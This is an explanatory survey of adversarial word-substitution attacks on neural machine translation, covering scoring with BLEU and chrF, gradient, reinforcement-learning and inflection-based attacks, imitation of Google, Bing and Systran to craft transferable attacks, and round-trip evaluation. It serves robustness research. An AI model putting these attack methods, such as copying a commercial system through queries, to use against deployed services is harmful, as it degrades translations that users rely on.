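# Black-box word-substitution attacks on neural machine translation

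## Translation models, word substitutions and query access

A black-box word-substitution attack on neural machine translation replaces a few words in a sentence with other correctly spelled words, so that a system that translated the original well mistranslates the new version. Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network trained on pairs of sentences in two languages. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit sentences and read the translations but cannot see inside the network. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) gives an example from a film review. An English-to-French system translated "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" accurately, but when "upsetting" replaced "desperate", the French output meant roughly "light and moving, endless".

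Most people who build these attacks want to find and repair a system's weaknesses. Google Translate alone handles hundreds of billions of words a day, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*, and some machine translation is used in medical and legal work, where errors can have serious consequences. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, point out that a system that translates a medical text well should translate it equally well when the patient's name or the document number changes, and that this does not always happen. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds a maintenance motive, presenting automatic attacks as a replacement for collecting bad translations and analysing them with a limited set of handcrafted error features.

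Engineers can then add the failures to the training data, a practice known as adversarial training, though this sometimes makes a model worse on ordinary text. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, found that it made translation models more robust without hurting their ordinary test performance, provided the altered sentences kept their meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, trained a small sentiment classifier against one word-substitution attack. Its accuracy under that attack rose from about 2% to 30%, but its accuracy on normal text fell from 77% to 62%.

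### From a sentence to a translation

An NMT system first splits the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One Google system split "Jet makers feud" into "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud". The system then looks up each token's embedding vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Tokens with related meanings tend to have nearby vectors, so attackers often look for replacement words among a word's nearest neighbours.

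The network has two halves. The encoder turns the embedding vectors into a new set of vectors, each of which carries information about the whole sentence. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the target vocabulary, and these probabilities depend on the source sentence and on the tokens it has already written:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

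Here x₁ to xₙ are the source tokens and y₁ to yₘ the tokens of the translation. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the human translation. In use, most systems rely on beam search, which keeps the five to ten most probable partial translations at each step and returns the best complete one. Changing one source word alters the probabilities at every step, and if an early token of the translation changes, the model predicts all later tokens from a different beginning. The damage can therefore extend well beyond the changed word's place in the sentence.

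Many attacks also use a second kind of network, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. It can be trained using only ordinary text in one language, with some words hidden at random. Given "The doctor ___ the patient", such a model might assign high probabilities to "examined" and "treated". An attacker can download one and run it without querying the translation system. The attacker can use it to find replacement words that fit the context and to measure how predictable the existing word is. Word Saliency speedup Local Search (WSLS), the 2021 attack central to this subject, uses predictability to decide which positions to try first.

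### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example for translation is a source sentence with a small change that causes a large fall in translation quality. Michel and colleagues require the change to preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of the translation. The source meaning must be preserved because a change in meaning should change the translation. For example, "He's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial" differ by only one word, but a system should translate them differently.

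Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, the paper that introduced WSLS, condensed the earlier literature into a formal definition. Let x be the original sentence and x′ the altered one, y and y′ the system's translations of them, and y_ref a reference translation, meaning a human translation of x that serves as the standard. Let S be a score for the similarity of two sentences. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

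- x′ lies within a small distance ε of x,
- S(y, y_ref) ≥ γ, so the original translation was acceptable,
- S(y′, y_ref) < γ′, where γ′ is lower than γ, so the new translation is not.

The second condition excludes sentences that the system was already mistranslating. The third has a weakness because y_ref is a translation of x, not of the x′ that the attacker submitted.

It is usually easier to tell whether an attack worked on a text classifier than on a translator. A sentiment classifier returns one label, and the attacker only needs to flip it. Morris and colleagues show a classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but switched to negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect". The correct label is positive in both cases, so the attack clearly worked. A translator returns a whole sentence, and a source sentence has many correct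 translations and many others that are wrong to different degrees. Replacing a source word, even with a near-synonym, may also change which word is correct in the translation.

Most word-substitution attacks on translation are untargeted, which means the attacker only wants to make the translation worse. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to force a particular word into the translation or keep one out.

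### Scoring a translation with BLEU and chrF

Human judgment is the best measure of translation quality, but it is slow and expensive, and an attack may need thousands of judgments. Researchers use automatic scores instead. The two most common both measure overlap with a reference translation.

BLEU calculates the share of single words in the machine translation that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares by a geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference. chrF uses sequences of characters, ignoring spaces. It averages precision (the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference) over several sequence lengths, does the same for recall (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation), and combines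 the two, usually with more weight on recall. Papers report both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

Jurafsky and Martin demonstrate how to calculate chrF by comparing the machine translation "witness of the past," with the reference "witness for the past,". They use only single characters and character pairs to keep the calculation short.

| | Share of the translation found in the reference | Share of the reference found in the translation |
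|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 17/17 | 17/18 |
| Character pairs | 13/16 | 13/17 |
| Average | 0.906 | 0.855 |

With recall weighted in the usual way, chrF = 5 × 0.906 × 0.855 / (4 × 0.906 + 0.855) = 0.86. BLEU scores the same pair much lower. If the comma counts as a word, 4 of 5 single words match, 2 of 4 pairs, 1 of 3 triples and 0 of 2 four-word sequences. BLEU uses the geometric mean of these four shares, which is zero because one of them is zero. BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of sentences, where such zeros rarely matter. Attack papers often apply it to single sentences. Scoring software usually adds a small correction for these, but changing one word can still change the score a lot.

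A good translation may also get a low score. If the reference is "The physician arrived late" and the system produces "The doctor came late", two of the four words match but no two neighbouring words do, so BLEU without the correction is again zero. When presenting BLEU in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni (2002) acknowledged that a translation that shares no words with the reference scores 0, however fluent it is. chrF penalises different endings on the same word less, but it cannot match "doctor" with "physician" either. Michel and colleagues found that chrF agreed with human ratings of adversarial sentences significantly better than BLEU did. BLEU nevertheless remained common in attack papers.

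Replacing source words creates a serious complication for an attacker, because the replacement may rightly change the translation and so lower the score even though the system has made no mistake. To address this, Zhang and colleagues translated the output back into the source language and compared the result with the sentence they had submitted.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network itself, including its weights and the probabilities it assigns to each output token. The attacker can therefore compute a loss, a number that rises as the correct translation becomes less probable, and the gradient of that loss. The gradient shows how to change each number in each embedding vector to raise the loss fastest.

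With images, an attacker can simply follow the gradient. Nudging every pixel a little gives another image, and one that looks the same to a person. Words allow no such nudge. If an attacker moves the embedding vector of "desperate" slightly in the harmful direction, the new vector almost certainly belongs to no word in the vocabulary, and there is nothing to type into the translator. White-box attackers have two ways around this:

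- Michel and colleagues used the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. For a word with vector wᵢ and a replacement with vector ŵ, the estimate is (ŵ − wᵢ) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at that position. It is a straight-line approximation, so it becomes less trustworthy the further ŵ lies from wᵢ.
- In TransFool, Sadrizadeh and colleagues let the vector move freely and then replaced it with the nearest vector that does belong to a token.

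*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives a rough indication of how much gradients help an attacker, based on attacks that change single letters. On French text, replacing letters chosen with gradients lowered BLEU to 4.27, while replacing letters at random lowered it to 6.98. When attackers could only swap letters already in the text, the scores were closer, at 4.87 with gradients and 5.20 at random. Gradients helped more when the attacker had more options, and a word has far more possible replacements than a letter.

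Commercial translators do not publish their weights, which is why *Translate your gibberish* (2023) calls white-box attacks impractical against online tools. An attacker can partly work around this with a surrogate, a translation model that the attacker fully controls. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to alter sentences, then submits them to the victim model, the system under attack. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) uses Marian NMT as the surrogate and mBART50, a multilingual model, as the victim. The attacker optimises on Marian, draws 100 candidate sentences, and tries them on mBART50. This approach depends on transfer, which means that the victim also fails on sentences built to break the surrogate.

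A black-box attacker has only the access that any member of the public has. In a "gray-box" attack, according to SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Black-box access to a translation model usually means submitting text and getting only text back, which makes attacks harder than they are on many classifiers. Many black-box attacks on classifiers rely on the scores returned along with the label. If confidence in the right label drops from 99% to 80%, the attacker knows that the last substitution helped. A translator returns only a string of words, which may look much the same after an unsuccessful substitution. The attacker can still compare the new translation with the old one, or run any other program on the text, but each new attempt requires a query, which is one sentence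 submitted to the victim model.

### Whole words and the four parts of an attack

Some of the earliest attacks on translation models scrambled letters, and typing errors do make these models translate worse. Zhang and colleagues exclude misspellings because a spell checker easily corrects them. A spell checker leaves a grammatical sentence of real words unchanged, and such a sentence is also closer to something a user might write.

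Replacing a word with another real word can change the meaning of the sentence. When Michel and colleagues restricted replacements to a word's ten nearest neighbours, one attack turned the French for "Why do this?" into "interrogate do this?". Scrambling "Pourquoi" into "Puorquoi" would have left the question readable. The neighbours can also include non-words. In another sentence, the attack chose "plsu", a typo for "plus" that was in the model's vocabulary.

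Morris and colleagues broke text attacks down into four components, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the same scheme for word replacement against translators. In plainer terms the parts are these:

- Candidate words are the replacements an attacker will consider for each position. They may come from a thesaurus, from neighbouring embedding vectors, or from the predictions of a masked language model.
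- Constraints discard candidates that would spoil the sentence. An attacker might insist on the same part of speech, limit the number of changed words, or require that a separate model rate the old and new sentences as similar.
- The search method decides which combinations to try and in what order. A common greedy method deletes each word in turn to see how much the output changes, then works through the positions from the most influential down. Genetic algorithms instead keep a population of altered sentences and recombine the best.
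- The stopping criterion settles when the attack has succeeded. For a classifier it is a wrong label. For a translator it might be a BLEU score below some threshold, or an output that has no word in common with the original translation at any position.

Candidates and constraints together determine which sentences an attacker may submit. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls this set the search space. It grows very quickly with the number of words replaced. A 20-word sentence with ten candidates per word has 200 possible one-word changes and 1,140,000 possible three-word changes. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), which studies word substitutions against classifiers, allowed each search 200 queries when generating training data and 2,000 in evaluation. For the 20-word sentence, 200 queries would cover every one-word change, but 2,000 would cover fewer than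 one in 500 of the three-word changes.

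## 2018 to 2020: the first attacks on translation models

### Misspelled words

Research on breaking NMT systems began with spelling mistakes. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) took French, German and Czech text from TED talks, misspelled many of the words, and had several systems translate the result into English. Some errors were artificial, such as swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Others were real mistakes from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays. Nematus, a system that had done well in translation competitions, scored 34.22 BLEU on the clean German text. It scored 3.39 with one swap in every word of four or more letters, and 0.61 with one keyboard typo in every word. Real errors, which Belinkov and Bisk could find for only about 40% of the words,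 lowered the score to 10.68.

This kind of attack needs almost no access to the system. Belinkov and Bisk chose errors without looking at a system's output, so they could run the same test on Google Translate. They also ran the text with human errors through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestion for every mistake it flagged, and translated it again. Google Translate's BLEU scores were as follows.

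| Source language | Clean text | Human errors | Human errors after spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The spell checker recovered just under a third of the loss in German, less than a fifth in French, and nothing in Czech. So Zhang and colleagues were a little optimistic when they set misspellings aside as easy to correct, though many of the human errors were homophones or wrong verb endings, which are real words that a checker may not flag. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial misspellings also helped a model translate text with large numbers of real ones significantly better.

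In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou compared random misspellings with gradient-chosen ones and found that gradients did not always help. On German, swapping letters at random did slightly more damage than choosing the swaps by gradient (BLEU 4.74 against 4.94). One misspelling per word ruined the output almost regardless of which letters changed, and Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that untargeted damage to such a brittle system was a poor way to compare attackers.

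The attacks with and without gradients differed clearly on a harder task, which was to remove one chosen word from the translation and leave the rest intact. On French, successful attacks changed 1.9 characters on average with gradients and 7.7 without. The attack with gradients used 2,300 queries and the black-box attack used 8,900. These look like totals for the whole test set of about 1,100 sentences, which would mean roughly two and eight queries per sentence. The black-box attacker in this comparison was weak because it chose its edits at random and did not use the translations to work out which edits were helping.

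Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if it produced a word outside the system's vocabulary. Otherwise an attack might turn German "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), which a good system should translate differently. An attacker who replaces whole words faces this problem with every replacement.

### Random words and gradient-guided words

Researchers developed the first word-replacement methods to train more robust translation models. Three of the papers have a first author named Cheng (two by Yong Cheng, one by Minhao Cheng), so they are easiest to tell apart by method name.

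Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym and found that 69.74% of the translations changed. The BLEU score between the old and new translations was 79.01. A changed translation may still be good, but some of these were clearly worse. Replacing one Chinese word for "not afraid of" with another changed the translation from "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI" to "They are not afraid to make Go AI".

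Their remedy was to train the model on altered sentences alongside the originals. Later researchers used the altering procedure as a baseline attack under the name AST-lexical, where AST stands for adversarial stability training. It picks a fifth of the positions at random. For the word xᵢ at such a position, it draws a replacement w from the rest of the vocabulary with probability

P(w | xᵢ) = exp(cos(E[xᵢ], E[w])) / Σᵥ exp(cos(E[xᵢ], E[v]))

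Here E[w] is the embedding vector of w, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions), and the sum runs over every word v except xᵢ.

The formula is meant to favour words of similar meaning, but as written it barely does. The closest possible neighbour is at most exp(1)/exp(−1), or about 7.4, times as likely to be drawn as the least related word in the vocabulary. If a word has ten good neighbours with a cosine of 0.8 and 30,000 unrelated words with a cosine of 0, the chance of drawing one of the ten is below one in a thousand. AST-lexical needs a set of embedding vectors but no gradients or queries. It does not try to find words that damage the translation, so outperforming it is weak evidence that another attack is strong.

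Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, kept the random positions but chose the words more carefully. Their method, AdvGen, first asks a language model for the ten most probable words at each chosen position. It then picks the one that best satisfies

x′ᵢ = argmax cos(e(w) − e(xᵢ), g)

where e(w) is the embedding of candidate w and g is the gradient of the translation loss at that position. In other words, it takes the candidate that lies most nearly in the harmful direction, however far away it is. This requires white-box access. As a training method AdvGen worked well, raising BLEU on ordinary test sets by up to 2.8 points for Chinese–English and 1.6 for English–German. *AdvAug* (2020) went up to 3.3 points further by also training on blends of the embeddings of such sentences.

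The language model ensures that a replacement fits its context, but the replacement can still change the meaning. The opening example of the AdvGen paper changes "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence about a handicapped man. The system's translation then included the mistake "one of her handicapped people". But the human translation of the original sentence no longer matched the changed sentence, so the system's mistake explains only part of the fall in score.

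### Michel and colleagues' success score

Michel and colleagues included meaning preservation in their evaluation of attacks. Their white-box attack, kNN ("k nearest neighbours"), uses the gradient estimate described earlier to compare replacing each word with each of its ten nearest neighbours, then makes the substitution with the highest estimate. In their experiments, it changed up to three words per sentence.

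To judge the result, they first calculate how much of its quality the translation has lost:

d = (S(y, y_ref) − S(y′, y_ref)) / S(y, y_ref)

As before, y and y′ are the translations of the original sentence x and the altered sentence x′. For the similarity score S they chose chrF. If the score does not fall, d is 0. They then add the similarity of the two source sentences:

success = S(x, x′) + d

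An attack succeeds if the total exceeds 1, or equivalently if d > 1 − S(x, x′). The translation must therefore lose a larger share of its score than the source sentence loses in similarity. A random jumble of words would destroy the translation (d near 1) but would have almost no similarity to the original, so its total would be unlikely to exceed 1.

One example in the paper is a French sentence about filing more lawsuits. The attack scrambled letters in three of the words, which left a source similarity of 0.81. The translation changed from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus", losing 84% of its score. The success score is therefore 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65. An attack succeeds if this sum exceeds 1, so with that source similarity, any loss above 19% would have been enough.

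In a second example, "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The sentence is so short that scrambling two words lowered the source similarity to 0.54. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month, but its chrF score did not drop. The total was therefore 0.54, and the attack counted as a failure. The reference was "This is from July, 1969", and the accidental match on "This is" probably made up for the missing "July".

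The averages for one French-to-English model, a Transformer (the dominant design for translation networks since 2017), show how word replacement compared with scrambling:

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word in the vocabulary | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.979 |
| Ten nearest neighbours (kNN) | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.965 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.088 |

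Michel and colleagues tested twelve combinations of language and model, and the kNN averages add up to between 0.91 and 0.98 in all of them. By this measure, even an attacker with full access to the network did more harm to the source sentence than to the translation when replacing whole words. However, the measure penalises word replacement heavily, because even a perfect synonym may share none of the letters that a scrambled word would keep. When Michel and colleagues compared the source sentences using METEOR, a score that recognises some synonyms, replacing words with their neighbours scored higher than scrambling for Czech and German. In 2022 other researchers proposed a calibrated version of the success score.

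### Seq2Sick

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, treated the attack as a single optimisation problem over the whole sentence. They add a shift δᵢ to the embedding vector xᵢ of every word and look for the shifts that minimise

L(x + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

The loss L is low when the attack succeeds. The second term adds up the lengths of the shifts. Because the lengths are not squared, this term tends to push most shifts to exactly zero, so only a few words change. Squared lengths would have produced small shifts everywhere. The third term measures the distance from each shifted vector to the nearest real word w, which discourages solutions in empty regions of the embedding space. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties.

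At every step the method also replaces each shifted vector with that of the nearest real word. When the researchers instead optimised freely and looked up the nearest words only at the end, the attack failed on all 100 sentences they tried in a related summarisation task. The same calculation therefore chooses both which words to replace and what to replace them with. It needs the victim model's gradients at every step, and later researchers measured this use of the model in queries.

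Seq2Sick tested two kinds of attack on an English-to-German model. The "non-overlapping" attack aimed to make the new translation differ from the original at every word position. It succeeded for 89.4% of sentences, changing an average of 3.5 words in source sentences that averaged 11.5 words, or about 30%. The keyword attack aimed to make the translation include randomly chosen German words. It succeeded every time with one keyword, using an average of 1.8 changes, and 69.6% of the time with three keywords, using an average of 5.3.

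The published examples make these rates less impressive. To achieve a non-overlapping translation, the attack changed "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water". To force the words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into the translation of a caption about two men in swim trunks, it put the word "dog" into the English, so a system that outputs "Hund" has translated correctly. As evidence that the altered sentences kept their meaning, the paper reports that a sentiment classifier's label changed for only 2.2% of them in the summarisation task. But such a classifier could easily give "splashing" and "unionists" the same label.

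### An agent trained to attack

In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues used no gradients from the victim. They trained a separate network, the agent, by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The agent processes a sentence from left to right and either keeps or replaces each token. The candidate replacements are up to 12 nearby tokens in the victim's embedding space, and when the trained agent is used, it always takes the nearest one.

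A second network, the discriminator, predicts whether the altered source still matches the reference translation. The agent receives a small reward for each step at which the discriminator accepts the pair. If it reaches the end of the sentence, it also receives a reward equal to the relative loss in BLEU, the same quantity d that Michel and colleagues use. If the discriminator rejects every sentence in the batch, the episode stops with a penalty. The agent therefore learns to damage translations while keeping the source close enough to pass the discriminator.

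On a Chinese-to-English Transformer, the agent lowered BLEU from 44.06 to 35.48. A gradient attack in the style of Michel and colleagues, which changed a fifth of the tokens, lowered it to 35.52. Human raters rated the similarity to the original sentences at 3.79 out of 5 for the agent and 3.88 for the gradient attack. Random noise lowered BLEU by a similar amount but scored only 1.45 for similarity.

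Two attacks on a sentence about a French presidential election show why the human ratings matter. A stronger gradient attack changed 16 candidates to 6 and the president to a foreign minister in the source. BLEU fell even though the translation accurately reflected both changes. The agent mostly rewrote Chinese numerals as digits, which preserved the meaning, but the resulting translation had voters electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic".

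Once trained, the agent can alter a new sentence without querying the victim or using a reference translation. But to train it, Zou and colleagues used the victim's vocabulary, embeddings and training sentence pairs, and needed about 30 hours on one graphics card. An outsider attacking a commercial service has neither the embeddings nor the training data. An agent trained on one system might still work against another. One trained against an older recurrent network did more damage to the Chinese-to-English Transformer than the agent trained on that Transformer. On English-to-German, it did only half as much damage.

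### Morpheus and the search over word endings

Of the attacks from this period, Morpheus comes closest to a practical black-box attack on words. In *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) asked whether language systems fail people who speak English as a second language or use a dialect. Such speakers often vary word endings, so Morpheus changes only inflections, the word forms that mark tense, number and similar features.

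The attack needs only the text that the translation model returns. For each noun, verb and adjective in the sentence, working from left to right, it lists the other forms of the word, submits the sentence once with each form, and scores the translations against a reference translation with BLEU or chrF. It keeps the form that lowers the score most, then moves to the next word with that change in place. It stops if the score reaches zero. If it reaches the end of the sentence first, it runs again from right to left.

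This greedy search is practical because a word usually has fewer than five inflected forms. A sentence with ten eligible words would need at most about 40 queries per pass. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that needing a query for every candidate is a limitation of black-box access, and that their search is workable only because words have so few inflections.

On 3,003 English-to-French test sentences, Morpheus lowered a large Transformer's BLEU score from 43.16 to 20.57, a drop of 52%, although the paper reports 56.25%. Changing every eligible word's inflection at random lowered the score only to 30.41, so the search accounts for a large part of the drop. In one sentence about Israeli warplanes, Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News", and the model produced French about Nicolas Sarkozy travelling to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For 1.4% of the test set,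 the model repeated the English instead of translating it.

Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate a sample of the altered sentences that had seriously degraded model performance. In 81% of ratings, native speakers of American English thought it likely or highly likely that the altered sentence meant the same as the original. In only 26% did they think a native speaker could have written it, and in most of the rest they attributed it to a learner. This is acceptable for the paper's purpose, since learners are the people at risk. It also means that running a grammar checker before translation would probably help, as the paper's reviewers suggested. Later work on attacking commercial services used Morpheus as a baseline.

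### Copying a commercial translator

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) submitted about 4.5 million English sentences to three closed systems, Google, Bing and Systran. They collected the German translations and trained a copy of each system on the resulting pairs. On a standard news test, each copy scored within 0.5 BLEU of the original: 31.5 against 32.0 for Google, 32.4 against 32.9 for Bing, and 27.6 against 27.8 for Systran. The researchers estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

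They then had white-box access to a close copy of the commercial system. Starting from a normal sentence, they used the copy's gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each position, ran the copy on each, and kept the most harmful one. They repeated this until the copy made the mistake they wanted, then sent the finished sentence to the commercial system. In one case, they changed "it's over 100°F" to "it's over 102°F", and Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C.

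In a larger test, Wallace and colleagues tried to make each system replace one word of its translation with an antonym. The attack worked on the copy of Google for 87.5% of sentences, and 22% of those successes transferred to Google itself, or about 19% of all the sentences attacked. The transfer rate was 12% for Bing and 23% for Systran. To test whether copying Google helped, they also attacked a model trained on public data. The adversarial sentences from that model worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those made on the copy.

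They also tested a defence in which the victim returns a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead any model being trained to copy it. In a simulation with another attack that used nonsense inputs, the strongest setting cut the transfer rate from 38% to 27%, but it also lowered the quality of the victim's translations.

An imitation attack makes almost all of its queries at the start. The 4.5 million queries amount to 4,500 per sentence for an attacker altering 1,000 sentences, but fewer than five per sentence for one altering a million. The method does not require the replacement tokens, many of which are word fragments, to form correctly spelled words or to preserve the meaning of the source.

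### Why whole words remained difficult

By the end of 2020, black-box attacks that replaced words with synonyms were already common against text classifiers. A genetic algorithm had fooled sentiment classifiers this way as early as 2018. Translation lagged behind partly because AST-lexical and AdvGen were training methods. Engineers who train their own model can use its embeddings and gradients, so they have no reason to limit themselves to a black-box method.

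The other difficulty was that a translation model returns no confidence score to guide the attack. Morpheus instead scored each output by comparing it with a reference translation. This is reasonable when only the endings of words change, because the roots stay the same and the reference remains roughly right. If an attacker can also replace "win" with "lose", a search for low scores will tend to select the substitutions that change the meaning most.

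## 2021: judging an attack by translating back

Morpheus could score translations against the original sentence's reference because it changed only word endings. Zhang and colleagues wanted to replace whole words, and they argued that scoring against that reference could then penalize a correct translation or miss one that was plainly wrong.

### When the correct translation changes

The paper's main example is a Chinese sentence in which the chairman of a meeting credits "high and new technologies" with the development of Asia, Europe and America. A recurrent network translated it fairly well but left out America. The attack then made three substitutions. In English, "held" became "said", "development" became "growth", and "high and new technologies" became "high-level leadership". The network's new translation differed from the old one only in those three places, so it was as accurate as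 before.

Its BLEU score against the reference nevertheless fell from 39.20 to 2.86. The first translation shares a run of ten words with the reference, from "that high and new technologies" to "the development of". The second shares at most two words in a row, such as "promoted the", so none of its three- or four-word sequences match. Yet the two translations score 49.83 against each other, not far below the 61.34 for the two Chinese sentences. The attack would also clearly succeed by Michel and colleagues' measure. With BLEU in place of chrF, its score is 0.61 + 0.93 = 1.54, and any score above 1 counts as a success.

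A human translation of the altered sentence would solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues wrote one for this example, and the new output shares nine consecutive words with it. But an attack may try hundreds of altered sentences for each original, and nobody can translate them all beforehand.

A Google Translate user reported a case of the opposite problem in October 2020. The user entered the ungrammatical sentence "John Biden just win the election" and received a Chinese sentence meaning that he had won. When the user changed "win" to "lost", Google returned exactly the same Chinese. The second translation is seriously wrong, but its score against the old reference is the same because the output is the same. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) had reported a similar reversal, in which Google translated "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" with the Chinese for "happy".

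### The round-trip definition

The reference-based definition given earlier judges an attack by S(y′, y_ref) < γ′, where S is a similarity score, y′ the translation of the altered sentence x′, and y_ref the human translation of the original x. Zhang and colleagues keep its other two conditions, that the source sentence changes only a little and that the original translation y was acceptable. In place of the last one, they compare each source sentence with its own round-trip translation. Let f be the victim model and g the back-translator, a second model that translates the victim's output back into the source language. The two reconstructed sentences are x̂ = g(f(x)) and x̂′ = g(f(x′)), and the adversarial effect is

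E(x, x′) = S(x, x̂) − S(x′, x̂′)

The altered sentence is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ < ε, S(y, y_ref) ≥ γ, S(x, x̂) ≥ δ and E(x, x′) ≥ α

The threshold δ ensures that round-trip translation preserves the original sentence reasonably well. The threshold α, between 0 and 1, sets how much worse the result must be for the altered sentence. Zhang and colleagues use BLEU for S throughout.

In the example about the meeting, "growth" in the altered sentence should come back as the Chinese for "growth". The altered sentence is then no harder to reconstruct than the original, so E correctly stays near zero. To calculate E for a new candidate, the attacker queries the victim once and runs the back-translator once. The condition S(y, y_ref) ≥ γ still requires a reference translation of the original sentence, but the attacker doesn't need one for the altered sentence.

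The Google case shows how sensitive E is to small details. Suppose the back-translator renders the Chinese as "John Biden just won the election". This differs from both "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election" by one word in the same position, so BLEU gives both pairs the same score, E is zero, and the attack fails. If the user had typed "won" instead of "win", the back-translation would have matched the original exactly, and the reversal would have counted as a successful attack.

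The new definition also drops Michel and colleagues' requirement that the source sentence keep its meaning. The limit ε restricts only how much the sentence may change, which in the WSLS experiments meant replacing 20% of the words. Zhang and colleagues separately require replacements to be real words that leave the grammar intact, but replacing "won" with "lost" meets both requirements. They describe the substitutions in the meeting example as synonyms, although "technologies" and "leadership" mean quite different things.

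This is a smaller defect than it may seem, because earlier researchers needed the meaning to stay the same partly so that the old reference would remain valid, and comparing with x′ itself removes that reason. A translation system should handle "lost" correctly even when it has replaced "won". But a successful attack under this definition is weaker evidence that a system is unstable, since the altered sentence may be stranger or harder to translate than the original. It is also of little use for judging the risk to the medical documents mentioned earlier, where the concern was that a harmless change to a name or number might spoil the rest of the translation.

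### Mean Decrease and Mean Percentage Decrease

To compare attacks over many sentences, Zhang and colleagues average the loss in reconstruction quality. For N attacked sentences, Mean Decrease (MD) and Mean Percentage Decrease (MPD) are

MD = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = S(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ) − S(x′ᵢ, x̂′ᵢ)

MPD = (1/N) Σᵢ PDᵢ, where PDᵢ = Dᵢ / S(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ)

If an original sentence has a reconstruction score of zero, both Dᵢ and PDᵢ are set to zero. MPD corrects for the fact that a sentence with a low original score has fewer points to lose. Neither measure uses a reference translation.

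The following two sentences and their round trips are invented. The BLEU scores are calculated without any correction for short sentences.

| | Sentence submitted | After the round trip | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1, original | The nurse gave the patient two tablets after lunch | The nurse gave the patient two tablets after lunch | 100 |
| Sentence 1, altered | The nurse gave the patient two tablets before lunch | The nurse gave the patient two tablets after lunch | 75.1 |
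| Sentence 2, original | The museum will close at noon for urgent repairs | The museum will shut at noon for urgent repairs | 59.7 |
| Sentence 2, altered | The gallery will close at noon for urgent repairs | The gallery will shut at noon for urgent work | 43.2 |

The first sentence loses 24.9 points, or 24.9% of its original score, and the second loses 16.5 points, or 27.7%. MD is therefore (24.9 + 16.5) / 2 = 20.7 points, and MPD is (24.9 + 27.7) / 2 = 26.3%.

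The first sentence gives the wrong time of day for the tablets. The second is still correct, since "shut" and "work" are reasonable alternatives to the original wording. Yet the second attack did more damage when measured by percentage.

### Paraphrases that count as damage

Real translation systems often produce this kind of paraphrase. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example of an English sentence saying that something "won't change students' behaviour instantly", which was translated into German and came back as "will not change student behavior immediately". The meaning stayed the same, but the BLEU score was 14.99, which ranked 1,947th among 1,997 sentences. A score based on SBERT, a network that maps sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors, was 98.07 out of 100.

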